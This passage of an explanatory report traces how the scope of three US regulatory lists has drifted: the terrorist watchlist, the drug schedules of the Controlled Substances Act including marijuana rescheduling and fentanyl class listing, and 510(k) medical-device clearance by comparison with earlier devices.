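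The agencies nevertheless rewrote their instructions and issued the first edition of the Watchlisting Guidance in July 2010. In December, officials told The Washington Post that one tip from a credible source could now be enough to list someone. Nominations rose from about 228,000 in fiscal year 2009 to about 469,000 in 2013. The number of people in TIDE doubled from 550,000 in March 2010 to 1.1 million at the end of 2013. The Intercept's *Watch Commander* (2014) quotes an internal document that called the millionth name "a milestone". PBS's *U.S. database of suspected terrorists doubled in recent years* (2014) attributes the database's growth to agencies submitting names more often after the attempted attack.

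HSPD-6 did not change during these years, so the watchlist's growth is a clear case of scope drift. The new guidance was probably not the only cause. Officials who had just seen a colleague's omission become a national scandal had good reason to submit more names, regardless of how the guidance was worded.

### The fifth edition

In August 2023 the agencies adopted a fifth edition. The text is not public, and the Senate committee's staff recommended that the screening center give Congress a copy. Two changes from that year are known in outline. First, listing someone now requires more identifying information. The FBI told CBS News (*U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people*, 2023) that it would not list people without enough of this information and would remove existing entries that had too little. Second, records may now include "substantive mitigating information", which probably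 means evidence that someone is not a threat.

There may have been a third change. In 2016 the published definition of a suspected terrorist covered conduct "related to" terrorism. Those words are missing from the definition the Senate committee printed in 2023, citing a letter the FBI sent that October. The agencies may have deliberately dropped the loosest part of the test, or the omission may be a copying error.

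### How many people are on it

Published totals for the watchlist may refer to people or to records. One person can have several records because each alias or alternative spelling may get its own. In December 2008 the list covered about 400,000 people but had about 1.1 million records, a total reported in the ACLU's *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist* (2009).

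| Date | Size | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2003 | about 120,000 | people | CBS News |
| April 2004 | about 150,000 | records | Senate Homeland Security Committee |
| December 2008 | about 1.1 million | records | ACLU |
| 2014 | about 800,000 | people | Congressional Research Service |
| 2017 | 1.16 million | people | CBS News |
| November 2022 | about 1.8 million | records | Senate Homeland Security Committee |
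| End of 2023 | about 2 million | people | CBS News |
| August 2024 | about 1.1 million | people | Oversight Board |

The last figure comes from a January 23, 2025 report on the watchlist by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs and has access to classified material. If the last two figures are both right, the list shrank by about 900,000 people in eight months, more than were on it in 2014.

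The 2 million may have been records, not people. The Senate committee's staff had heard of 1.8 million records a year earlier, and ordinary growth could have brought that to 2 million by the end of 2023. If so, the number of people would have been much lower, and might have barely changed since 2017. But Monte Hawkins, a White House official who helped oversee the policy, spoke of "2 million people" to CBS.

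It is also possible that the government removed hundreds of thousands of entries. It applied the new requirement for identifying data to the whole list in 2024, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, and the FBI had already announced that files with little identifying data would be removed. The number of Americans changed little, from just under 7,000 records in 2022 to about 6,000 people in 2024. That would make sense if the removed files mostly concerned foreigners, but also if foreigners had more duplicate records.

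Both explanations could be partly true, and one of the figures could also simply be wrong. The screening center does not publish the size of the list, and when the Congressional Research Service briefed Congress in May 2024, it had to rely on media reports for the total. It is therefore unclear from public evidence whether the watchlist has recently halved or has stayed about the same size for seven years.

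### Audits and old entries

The Justice Department's Inspector General, its internal auditor, examined the list several times in the list's first years. In a June 2005 audit, the office found incomplete and inaccurate records and could not confirm that everyone who belonged on the list was there. In 2007 the auditors tested 105 records that the screening center had already checked for quality, and found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them. They also found that the center had needed to correct or remove a record in 45% of the resolved complaints they reviewed. People are more likely to complain when something has gone wrong, so the 45% rate is not an estimate for the whole list.

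A 2008 audit found weaknesses in how Justice Department agencies nominated people to the watchlist. In the largest review, in May 2009, the auditors examined 68,669 identities that the FBI had nominated and found that about 24,000, or 35%, were tied to outdated case information. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, called this a 35% error rate. Outdated case information does not by itself show that a person is harmless, but when the auditors looked more closely at a sample of these records, they found that most did not belong on the list.

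The same audit also found that, in a separate sample of terrorism investigations, the FBI had failed to nominate 15% of the subjects who should have been on the list. When it cleared someone and closed the case, it failed to remove them from the list 8% of the time and removed them late 72% of the time.

Agencies disagree on whether a duty to remove people from the watchlist comes from HSPD-6. GAO stated in 2012 that the directive requires an agency to supply the information needed to remove a person who no longer has a link to terrorism. The FBI told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that the directive contains no such requirement. The directive does call for "accurate, and current information", which arguably amounts to the same requirement, but it sets no deadline and assigns nobody to check.

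Russ Travers, who helped create the list, told CBS News that it probably included many people who had died without the government knowing. Officials said they had too few staff to audit every file regularly. The Oversight Board confirmed that the government prioritizes acquiring new information over reviewing what it already has.

### Asking to come off

Travelers who think they are on the list can complain to the Department of Homeland Security. GAO found that US citizens and residents filed about 20,000 complaints between December 2021 and September 2023, but only 289, or 1.5%, involved the watchlist. Many of the others came from people who had been randomly selected for screening. Name confusion is also common. The Oversight Board reported that 40% of initial matches to the list turn out to be a different person.

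The government removed the person from the list in 88 of the 289 cases. The Board found a similar rate among 268 listed Americans who complained in 2022 and 2023, about a third of whom were removed. The error rate for the whole list could be different, because those who complain are not a random sample and some removals may reflect new information instead of an original error. Still, the removal rate is high for entries that were supposed to be reviewed every year.

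In another count, which covers only 2022, 370 complainants believed they were on the list, and 9 of them were. This is hard to reconcile with the Board's figure of 268. Perhaps most of the listed travelers had not guessed why officers kept stopping them, or the 9 may refer to a narrower list, such as the No Fly List.

Travelers who complain usually learn little. The government tells Americans whether they are on the No Fly List, but it neither confirms nor denies any other listing. One Stanford doctoral student fought in court for nine years before the FBI admitted that an agent had listed her by checking the wrong box on a form.

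### The case for a broad list

Officials who defend the list describe it as an early warning system, not a finding of guilt. Travers said that an entry means an agency thinks a person "needs a closer look". On this view, a low threshold is reasonable because the usual consequence of being listed is modest. The *2013 Watchlist Guidance* also gives collecting information as one of the list's purposes. When officers meet someone on the list, they can report where the person was traveling and with whom, and analysts can use that to strengthen the case or drop it. A narrower list would include fewer people about whom little is known, and encounters with those people might add the most information.

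Removing people carries risks too. Omar Mateen, who killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in June 2016, had been on the watchlist while the FBI investigated him, and came off it when the FBI closed the case. His case helps explain why an official might hesitate to approve a removal, although keeping him on the list would not necessarily have prevented the shooting, since he bought his guns legally and the watchlist did not bar such purchases.

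The Senate Homeland Security Committee observed that no terrorist has brought down a US aircraft since the government expanded the list and its airport screening. Reinforced cockpit doors, better scanners and wars abroad may also have helped prevent such attacks, and the watchlist's contribution is unknown.

Critics say nobody has shown that the list works. Just Security argues that officials can list a person who probably does not meet the criteria, as long as they reasonably think the person might. This fairly describes reasonable suspicion, which can be met even when the chance is below 50%. It also calls the ban on listing people "solely" because of religion or ethnicity meaningless, since one additional fact is enough to get around it. The Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, found almost entirely Muslim names in leaked watchlist data. This could reflect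 bias, a focus on groups such as al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the names alone.

The Intercept reported on a leaked 2013 breakdown of the watchlist, which then held 680,000 people. About 280,000 of them, or two-fifths, had no recognized affiliation with a terrorist group. Some may have been dangerous individuals acting alone. But if the breakdown is accurate, officials relied heavily on inference to decide that a very large number of people met the threshold.

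A broad list can also be less useful for security, because searching harmless people takes up officers' limited time. Defenders and critics both want better files, and the 2023 rule on identifying information may partly address both sides' concerns. They disagree mainly about how much being listed harms a person, a question that has also divided the courts.

### The court cases

Since the threshold comes from a presidential directive rather than a statute, most challengers have relied on the Constitution, in particular the right to due process before the government takes away someone's liberty.

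In *Latif v. Holder*, thirteen US citizens who could not board flights sued over the No Fly List. In June 2014 a federal judge in Oregon, Anna Brown, ruled that the complaint process was unconstitutional because it gave them no notice of their status, no reasons and no real chance to respond. The government then began telling Americans whether they were on the list and, where security allowed, giving an unclassified summary of the reasons. In 2019 an appeals court upheld the revised process and found that the criteria were not too vague for the plaintiffs still on the list, leaving the threshold for listing unchanged.

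*Elhady v. Kable* concerned the whole watchlist. Anas Elhady, one of the 23 American plaintiffs, said border officers held him for hours in a freezing cell when he returned from Canada, until he needed hospital treatment. In September 2019 a federal judge in Virginia, Anthony Trenga, ruled for the plaintiffs. He noted that officials could list people without any evidence that they had committed or would commit a crime, and found the risk of mistakes too high.

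The Fourth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in March 2021. It held that delays and searches at airports and borders, even repeated ones, did not take away a liberty that the Constitution protects. It also held that the government had not publicly damaged the plaintiffs' reputations, because it kept their status confidential. The list's secrecy, one of the critics' main complaints, thus helped the government win. Because the court found no loss of a protected liberty, it did not have to decide whether the safeguards were adequate. The court therefore left the agencies' reading of "appropriately suspected" in place without endorsing it.

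The Supreme Court considered only whether the government can end a lawsuit by taking the plaintiff off the list. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, said that FBI agents told him in Sudan in 2010 that he was on the No Fly List and offered to help remove him if he became an informant. The government took him off in 2016, while his lawsuit was pending, and then argued that the case was over. An official declared that Fikre would not go back on the list based on the information then available.

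In *FBI v. Fikre* (March 2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let Yonas Fikre's lawsuit continue even though the government had taken him off the No Fly List, because the government's declaration did not rule out listing him again if he did the same things in the future, such as attending a particular mosque. The ruling makes it harder for the government to avoid a judgment by removing a plaintiff from the list before a court decides the case. It did not address whether the original listing was lawful.

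### Domestic terrorism and the list since 2025

By May 30, 2025, the Terrorist Screening Center had been renamed the Threat Screening Center, the name used in the *Threat Screening Center File* (2025), a manual for police users. The center's work already extended beyond terrorism. In 2015 the Attorney General allowed it to keep a list of people involved in transnational organized crime, and the list had about 40,000 names by 2023. In October 2017 President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), on sharing information about other threats, including hackers, foreign spies and weapons traffickers. The Attorney General authorized more datasets the following year. These are separate from the terrorist watchlist, so the new name does not mean that the watchlist's threshold has changed.

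Trump restarted the numbering in his second term, so there is now another NSPM-7 on a different subject, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence*. He signed it on September 25, 2025. It directs the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces, teams of federal and local officers, to investigate networks behind political violence. It associates such violence with views including "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity." Attorney General Pam Bondi followed the memorandum in December 2025 by ordering the FBI to compile a list of groups whose acts may amount to domestic terrorism.

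The 2025 memorandum did not set new criteria for the watchlist, and Bondi's list covers groups, not individuals. The published definition of a known terrorist includes members of designated foreign groups but does not mention domestic groups. Under those criteria, an official would still need reasonable suspicion about each member of a domestic group to list that person. The published rules also still ban listing people solely for protected speech.

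The memorandum could still enlarge the list by leading the FBI to investigate more domestic groups. Many nominations come from FBI investigations, so more investigations would probably lead to more nominations, and the counterterrorism center does not review the purely domestic ones. It is not known whether this has happened, because the government does not publish how many people it lists for domestic terrorism and no public data link the memorandum to any additions.

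Weak domestic listings are not new, and they have affected more than one political side. In January 2026 a Senate committee released documents about a Catholic school teacher in Texas, whom the FBI put on a domestic terrorist watchlist and monitored for nearly two years on unverified information. The monitoring must have begun well before the 2025 memorandum. The Daily Signal's *FBI Improperly Surveilled Catholic School Teacher for Two Years, Senate Report Details* (2026) reported that the committee released the documents on the fifth anniversary of the January 6 attack on the Capitol.

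The list now gets less outside scrutiny. Trump fired the Oversight Board's Democratic members a few days after it published its watchlist report. By April 2026 the Board had a single member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). GAO can still audit the list. In March 2025 it made 24 recommendations on nominations and complaints, and the agencies that commented accepted all of them. But the complaint figures it published that August end in September 2023, two years before the memorandum.

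## Drug schedules under the US Controlled Substances Act

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts restricted drugs into five classes, called schedules, with the strictest controls in Schedule I. The lists of drugs in each schedule are public. Congress wrote the first lists into the act. It can still add a drug by passing a law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025) explains, but the act also lets the Attorney General add, move or remove drugs. The Attorney General has delegated most of this work to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department.

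### Three findings for each schedule

Before the DEA places a drug in a schedule, it normally has to make three findings about the drug: its potential for abuse, its medical use, and its safety or tendency to cause dependence.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Safety or dependence | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety under medical supervision | Heroin, LSD |
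| II | High | Yes, or with severe restrictions | May cause severe dependence | Fentanyl, methamphetamine |
| III | Lower than I and II | Yes | May cause moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Ketamine, anabolic steroids |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | May cause limited dependence compared with III | Diazepam (Valium) |
| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | May cause limited dependence compared with IV | Pregabalin |

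Schedule I is the only schedule for drugs without an accepted medical use, and it also requires a high potential for abuse. The act therefore has no schedule for a drug with no accepted medical use and little potential for abuse.

DEA must consider eight factors, including the drug's pharmacology, its history of abuse and its risk to public health, but the act does not specify how to weigh them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which evaluates drugs for the health department, has never defined "potential for abuse", according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026). GAO recommended in September 2026 that FDA write down its criteria. National Law Review's *Marijuana Rescheduling Temporarily Paused* (2026) explains that these should cover how staff compare one substance's potential for abuse with another's.

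### The health department and DEA

In 1970 the Senate passed a bill that gave the Attorney General full control over scheduling and required only "advice" from the health secretary. Doctors, scientists and members of the House objected that scheduling decisions were mostly medical. The House strengthened the health secretary's role, and its version became law.

DEA must ask the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific evaluation of a drug and a recommended schedule before it starts the ordinary scheduling process. If HHS recommends leaving the drug uncontrolled, DEA cannot control it. HHS's scientific and medical findings bind DEA until formal rulemaking begins, and DEA must give them significant deference after that. The Justice Department's legal opinion *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024) interpreted the law this way and also settled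 a dispute over medical use.

The law professor Mason Marks argues in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* (2025) that this division of power has collapsed, and that law enforcement officials have taken over decisions Congress reserved for health experts. GAO's audit gives a different impression. According to High Times' *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (2026), the auditors examined 208 substances on which DEA took action between 2020 and 2025. The law required an HHS evaluation for 95 of them. DEA had made a final decision on 84 of those and agreed with HHS every time.

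That record shows that DEA was not overruling HHS, at least in those years, but it leaves unclear which agency had more influence, since HHS may have adopted DEA's standards or avoided recommendations that DEA would resist. The two agencies did disagree about marijuana, mainly over what counts as medical use.

### DEA's test for accepted medical use

Schedule I is for drugs with "no currently accepted medical use in treatment in the United States", a phrase the act does not define. DEA at first treated FDA approval as decisive. In 1987 a federal appeals court in Boston rejected that approach in a case about MDMA (ecstasy). DEA took MDMA out of Schedule I in January 1988 and put it back two months later after reconsidering the evidence.

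Soon after the act passed, several organizations petitioned to move marijuana from Schedule I to Schedule V. The government denied the petition three times, and each time the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sent the case back for more analysis. In 1989 DEA denied it again, using an eight-part test that required, among other things, that a drug be generally available and that a substantial segment of American doctors use it. In 1991 the court found that a Schedule I drug could not logically meet some of these requirements, because the schedule itself prevents ordinary medical use.

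DEA replaced the test in 1992. A drug would have an accepted medical use if FDA had approved it or recognized it as generally safe and effective, or if it met all five of these conditions:

- its chemistry is known and reproducible,
- there are adequate safety studies,
- adequate and well-controlled studies prove that it works,
- qualified experts accept it, and
- scientific evidence about it is widely available.

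DEA took these conditions largely from the standards for approving new drugs and concluded that marijuana met none of them. In 1994 the court upheld the decision, asking only whether DEA's reading was reasonable, as courts generally did at the time. DEA used the same test to deny more petitions in 2001, 2011 and 2016.

Unlike the old test, the new one was logically possible for a Schedule I drug to pass. Passing was still difficult, because proving that a drug works requires large clinical studies, and Schedule I makes those studies harder to conduct.

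### HHS's test and the legal opinion

In October 2022 President Joe Biden asked the two departments to review how federal law classifies marijuana. By then doctors had far more experience with it than they had in 1992. Between 1996 and the 2024 opinion, 38 states legalized medical marijuana.

HHS accepted that a drug could qualify under DEA's test, but thought there should be another way to qualify. In 2023 it proposed a two-part test. A drug passes the first part if licensed health professionals have widespread experience with a medical use of it under state programs, and the bodies that regulate medicine recognize that use. It passes the second if at least one such use has "some credible scientific support", which can come from studies too weak for FDA approval.

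Marijuana passed both parts of the test. HHS found that more than 30,000 professionals in 43 states and other jurisdictions could recommend it, and more than six million registered patients could use it for at least 15 conditions. HHS also found credible evidence that marijuana could treat pain, loss of appetite, and nausea and vomiting. But no professional medical organization recommended the drug, and one advised against it.

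Under DEA's test, marijuana had no accepted medical use and therefore stayed in Schedule I. Under HHS's test, it could go in a lower schedule, and HHS recommended Schedule III because of its findings on abuse and dependence.

In April 2024 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, largely agreed with HHS. It reasoned that "accepted" ordinarily means widely used or generally approved, so officials have to look at what doctors actually do. DEA's test left out doctors' widespread experience with a drug and state regulators' approval of its use. The office also noted that Congress explicitly mentions FDA approval elsewhere in the act, so it could have written FDA's standards into the definition of Schedule I if it had wanted medical use to depend on them.

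The Justice Department acknowledged some tension with the court decisions of 1991 and 1994. But the evidence in those cases was mostly anecdotal, and the court had left open whether DEA's position would survive if nearly all doctors supported marijuana. DEA objected mainly that the new test gave too much weight to states' decisions.

The opinion is convincing on why DEA's test was too narrow, but less conclusive on whether HHS's test requires enough evidence. The act does not specify how much scientific support a medical use needs, so requiring only "some" was a policy choice as well as a reading of the text. State legalization can also reflect what voters or legislators want rather than what doctors think, although doctors' experience is a separate part of the test.

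In *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*, Kreit (2026) describes a significant divide within the government over how to interpret the scheduling provisions. Under HHS's reading, drugs other than marijuana could also leave Schedule I if enough states set up medical programs for them and some credible studies supported their use.

### Marijuana since 2024

In May 2024 the Justice Department proposed moving marijuana to Schedule III. *Reading Tea Leaves on Marijuana* (2024) points out that the Attorney General signed the proposal, whereas DEA's administrator had signed other recent ones. In January 2025 the judge in charge paused the hearing process.

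President Donald Trump revived the effort on December 18, 2025, with an executive order directing the Attorney General to reschedule the drug. In April 2026 the acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, moved FDA-approved products containing marijuana and marijuana covered by a state medical license to Schedule III without waiting for a new hearing. His order took effect on April 28. All other marijuana stayed in Schedule I, including what shops sell for recreational use, so the same plant can belong to either schedule depending on the seller's license.

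Mondaq's *Relief, Finally?* (2026) explains that Blanche used a power to schedule drugs as international treaties require, which lets the Attorney General skip the usual findings and public comments. He therefore did not have to choose between the two tests for medical use. The scheduling change was valuable to medical marijuana businesses because federal tax law denies ordinary deductions to sellers of Schedule I and II drugs.

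DEA held a hearing from June 29 to July 15 on rescheduling the rest of the drug. The agency supported the change but allowed only opponents to take part as outside parties. According to Tobacco Reporter's *DEA Backs Cannabis’ Medical Utility at Hearings* (2026), it reasoned that supporters did not meet the legal definition of an "interested person".

On September 29, DEA's chief administrative law judge, Derek Julius, paused the case to consider a new GAO audit. GAO had found gaps in both agencies' written procedures for scheduling drugs, and three opponents of rescheduling argued that these gaps undermined the evaluation of marijuana. GAO had not concluded that the evaluation was wrong. The Drug Report's *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026) says that FDA told GAO it had never meant the two-part test to be the standard. If so, it is unclear whether FDA would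 use the test for other drugs.

The judge admitted the audit as evidence but refused to reopen the hearing (Legal 500, *The Week In Weed*, 2026). *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reported on November 6 that both sides had filed their last arguments and were waiting for the judge's recommendation. DEA's administrator will then review it, and opponents can challenge a final rule in court.

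The April order is also in dispute. In late October, DEA issued guidance that limited the order's benefits for businesses with both medical and recreational licenses, according to Legal 500's *Recent DEA Rescheduling Policies That Seem To Mar Earlier Marijuana Gains* (2026). On November 20, *Challenges To DEA Medical Marijuana Enforcement Ramp Up* (Reisman, 2026) reported that the D.C. appeals court had sped up lawsuits by medical marijuana operators against new DEA rules. On November 25, opponents of rescheduling asked the same court to overturn the April order, according to *Anti-Pot Coalition Says DOJ's Rescheduling Is Fatally Flawed* (Reisman, 2026).

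### Temporary scheduling and the analogue law

Scheduling a drug can take years, while a chemist can alter a banned molecule much faster. In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General temporarily put a substance in Schedule I to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". An emergency order does not require the three usual findings, but the Attorney General cannot issue one for a drug that FDA has approved for sale.

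The first orders lasted a year and could be extended for six months. Orders now last two years and can be extended for one more. DEA listed seven nitazenes, a family of powerful synthetic opioids, on October 15, 2025. The order runs until October 2027 unless the agency extends it, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Slaps Seven Deadly Opioids into Schedule I Lockdown*.

Most temporary listings have become permanent. DEA's chronological record, *Scheduling Actions* (2025), includes 26 substances that the agency first scheduled temporarily between 1985 and 2003, and 23 of them ended up permanently in Schedule I. Emergency orders have also become the usual way to add substances to that schedule. Roughly nine in ten of the individual substances that DEA added to Schedule I between March 2011 and November 2025 were first listed by emergency order.

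The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 covers drugs that are not on any schedule. It lets prosecutors treat a substance intended for human consumption as a Schedule I drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a Schedule I or II drug. The substance must also have a similar effect on the central nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. FDA-approved drugs are exempt.

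Under the analogue law, a chemical is usually compared with a scheduled drug in a criminal trial, whereas regulators make the comparisons that decide which medical devices can go on sale. Prosecutors have to prove the similarity again in each case, and juries can reach different conclusions about the same chemical. The law therefore extends Schedule I controls to an unknown number of drugs without listing them.

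### Listing fentanyl variants as a class

Fentanyl is a powerful opioid that doctors use for pain and anesthesia. Illegal manufacturers also make it, along with many close variants. From July 2015 to early February 2018, DEA issued temporary orders for 17 variants by name, including seven on February 1, 2018.

Five days later, DEA temporarily listed all "fentanyl-related substances" at once. The order defined the class by structure, as fentanyl with one or more of five kinds of chemical change, such as replacing one of the molecule's rings or attaching certain groups of atoms at particular places. A chemist can combine these changes. For example, if each of the five had 30 options, there would be 30^5, or 24.3 million, combinations. Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026) puts the size of the class at up to 24 million chemicals.

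The 2018 order expanded Schedule I without a change in the statute. Congress kept extending it because the ordinary process could not evaluate so many substances one at a time. In July 2025 the HALT Fentanyl Act made the class-wide listing permanent by writing it into the statute.

Supporters of class-wide listing argue that a list of names will always be out of date. A manufacturer who changes one part of a molecule can sell the new version until DEA notices it, collects evidence and publishes another order. With a class definition, the new version is illegal before anyone makes it. Prosecutors also need only prove that a chemical fits the definition, not that its effects resemble those of a listed drug.

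Critics object that the class covers compounds that nobody has shown to be harmful. Most have never been made, so there is no evidence about their effects. The definition uses chemical structure as a proxy for danger, but small changes in structure can greatly alter what a drug does. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is chemically related to opioids that people abuse, and it was in Schedule II until the government removed it in the early 1970s. A fentanyl variant that reversed overdoses would start in Schedule I, where research is harder. Showing that it was harmless would not protect someone from prosecution for possessing it.

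The fentanyl family has already produced useful medicines. DEA placed the anesthetics sufentanil and alfentanil in Schedule I in the 1980s and later moved both to Schedule II. These moves show that a drug can leave Schedule I once it has an accepted medical use, and that a compound in Schedule I may still have medical value.

By November 2025, DEA had separately listed 31 members of the class by name, all in Schedule I. Officials had reasons to examine these particular compounds, so they are not a random sample of the class. This limits how far supporters can cite them as evidence that the definition identifies dangerous drugs. The case for class-wide listing is stronger for variants that dealers are likely to sell than for the millions that nobody has made or tested.

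Manufacturers can also switch to a different family of drugs, such as nitazenes, which are too distantly related to fentanyl to fall within the class. DEA began listing nitazenes individually in August 2020 and had added 19 by the end of October 2025. The timing is consistent with the fentanyl ban pushing manufacturers toward nitazenes, but other changes in the drug trade could also explain the shift.

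### How much the schedules have grown

The 1970 act named 81 substances in Schedule I, including marijuana, heroin and LSD. By November 2025 the schedule had roughly tripled, to about 240. This estimate adds the individual substances in DEA's chronological record to the original list and subtracts those that later left the schedule. It excludes the fentanyl class and other chemicals that an earlier listing covered. The count is probably somewhat low because the record omits some drugs that Congress added directly, including several in 2012.

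DEA's record shows about 270 newly listed substances across all five schedules since 1971. About 165 went into Schedule I, just under 50 of them through 2010 and nearly 120 from 2011 to November 2025. Many of the later additions are synthetic versions of cannabis, stimulants or opioids. The growth therefore came largely from a larger number of drugs and a fast procedure for listing them, rather than from a new interpretation of the three findings.

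DEA has continued to add drugs since then. On May 22, 2026, it temporarily put 2-fluorodeschloroketamine, a chemical relative of ketamine, in Schedule I, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Hands Dipentylone Its Own VIP Spot on the Naughty Drug List*.

Any count depends on what is treated as one substance. The fentanyl class is a single entry in the record even though it may cover 24 million chemicals, and "anabolic steroids" is also one entry. But DEA sometimes gives a separate entry to a chemical that was already illegal as a variant of a listed drug.

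Removals are much rarer. The record has 20 entries for drugs leaving the schedules, but only about 16 are separate, lasting removals. One of the other entries is for MDMA, which was off the schedules for less than two months in 1988. Another is a 1997 proposal to remove the diet drug fenfluramine. DEA withdrew that proposal in 2003, then removed the drug in 2022.

Most of the lasting removals were from Schedule II, and several involved drugs that block the effects of opioids. Only two were from Schedule I. DEA removed dextrorphan, a relative of a common cough medicine, in 1976 and TFMPP, a synthetic drug it had listed only temporarily, in 2004.

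## Medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices

FDA also regulates medical devices, and it judges most of the new ones it reviews by comparing them with devices already on sale. A device that is similar enough avoids the strictest kind of review. Over many rounds of comparison, FDA can clear devices very different from the original without changing its test.

### Three classes and two routes to market

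Before 1976, FDA generally did not review devices before they went on sale. The Medical Device Amendments, which became law on May 28 of that year, created three classes based on how much regulation a device needs to be reasonably safe and effective. For class I devices, such as tongue depressors and elastic bandages, general rules such as those on manufacturing quality are enough. Class II devices, such as powered bone drills, may also need special controls, for example a registry of patients. A device belongs in class III if it supports life, is important to health or may pose an unreasonable risk, and there is too little information to know whether lighter controls would be enough. Pacemakers and replacement heart valves are in class III.

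A class III device normally needs premarket approval. To get it, the manufacturer must provide evidence that the device is safe and effective, usually including data from patients. The law automatically puts a new device in class III unless it is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed device that does not need premarket approval. The older device is called the predicate, and the new device joins its class. The route to market through substantial equivalence is called 510(k), after the section of the law that requires manufacturers to notify FDA at least 90 days before selling a device. FDA calls a successful outcome a clearance, not an approval.

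Congress meant the 510(k) route to be a "short-term expedient" while FDA classified the devices already on the market, according to *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) by the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the government on health. It became the main route instead. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009) found that manufacturers listed about 50,000 devices with FDA in fiscal years 2003 to 2007. About 31% had come through 510(k) and 1% through premarket approval, and 67% were exempt from review.

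### The test for substantial equivalence

The 1976 law did not define "substantially equivalent". A House committee report said the term was not limited to identical devices. FDA quoted that report in its 1986 memorandum *Premarket Notification Review Program*, which set out the agency's own interpretation. In 1990 Congress wrote FDA's review practice into the statute.

Under the current test, described in FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a new device must first have the same intended use as the predicate, though the specific conditions it treats can differ. For example, a metal plate for fractures at both the middle and the ends of a long bone has the same intended use as a plate for the middle only, because both hold broken long bones in place.

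FDA then compares the device's technology with that of the earlier device. If the materials, design, energy source or other features differ significantly, reviewers must decide whether the change raises "different questions of safety and effectiveness". If it does, the device fails the test and normally stays in class III. Otherwise, the manufacturer must still show that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market.

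One of FDA's examples is a knee implant with a new coating. The predicate's coating is chemically different, so the technology has changed. But for either coating, reviewers would want to know whether the body tolerates it and whether it affects how the implant stays in place. The new coating therefore raises no different questions, and the manufacturer can go on to provide test data.

This step leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment. Almost any two implants raise the same questions if the questions are as general as whether the material wears out. Since 1997, the law has also limited FDA to requesting the minimum information necessary to decide whether a device with different technology is equivalent.

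### How small differences add up

A device can be substantially equivalent to the one before it without being substantially equivalent to the one before that. GAO pointed out that FDA could compare a device submitted in 2008 with the 20th version of a device sold before 1976. If each of 20 successive versions of an implant were 3% larger than the one before, the last would be about 80% larger than the original, although each reviewer would have seen a difference of only 3%.

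Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, call this cycle of repeated small changes "predicate creep." It is a form of scope drift that can happen even if FDA interprets and applies the test the same way every time.

GAO reviewed FDA files and found that all the class II and III devices cleared in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 had the same intended use as a device already on the market, but 14% had new technological characteristics. If that rate applied independently to each step, a chain of ten clearances would have a 78% chance of including at least one technological change. Most such changes may be harmless, and Lefkovich and Rothenberg note that laboratory testing usually controls the risk from small ones.

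Manufacturers can also combine features from several predicates. FDA gives the example of a dialysis catheter with one end like an earlier catheter's and a tip like another's. Each feature may have a good record by itself, but there may be no experience with the combination.

### The DePuy hip

In July 2008 FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL Acetabular Cup System, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup, without requiring a clinical study. Two months later, Australia's national registry of joint replacements reported that unusually many patients with this implant needed further surgery to repair or replace it. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the implant needed further surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements.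 DePuy recalled it worldwide the same year.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, New England Journal of Medicine, 2013) traced the implant's predicates, the earlier devices used as comparisons for clearance, then the predicates of those predicates and so on. Using FDA's database and freedom-of-information requests, it found 95 devices going back more than five decades, including 52 cup components and 15 balls and sleeves.

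According to Lefkovich and Rothenberg's account of the study, the ASR XL had a unique combination of three characteristics, and DePuy had justified them by comparison with different predicates. The lack of testing on that combination may have mattered more than the number of steps in the chain, so the chain's length does not prove that gradual change caused the failures.

Small changes in an implant's size can also affect how often it fails. In research published in The Lancet and reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the failure rate of metal-on-metal hips rose by 2% for each extra millimeter of size. By that estimate, an implant 10 millimeters larger would fail about a fifth more often. More than half a million Americans had metal-on-metal hips.

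A clinical trial might have revealed the problem before the implant went on sale, but only if it was large and long enough. The 13% rate was a five-year figure, so a short trial could have missed much of it. Rita Redberg, one of the three researchers, acknowledged in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that even premarket approval does not always involve randomized trials.

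### Class III devices on the lighter route

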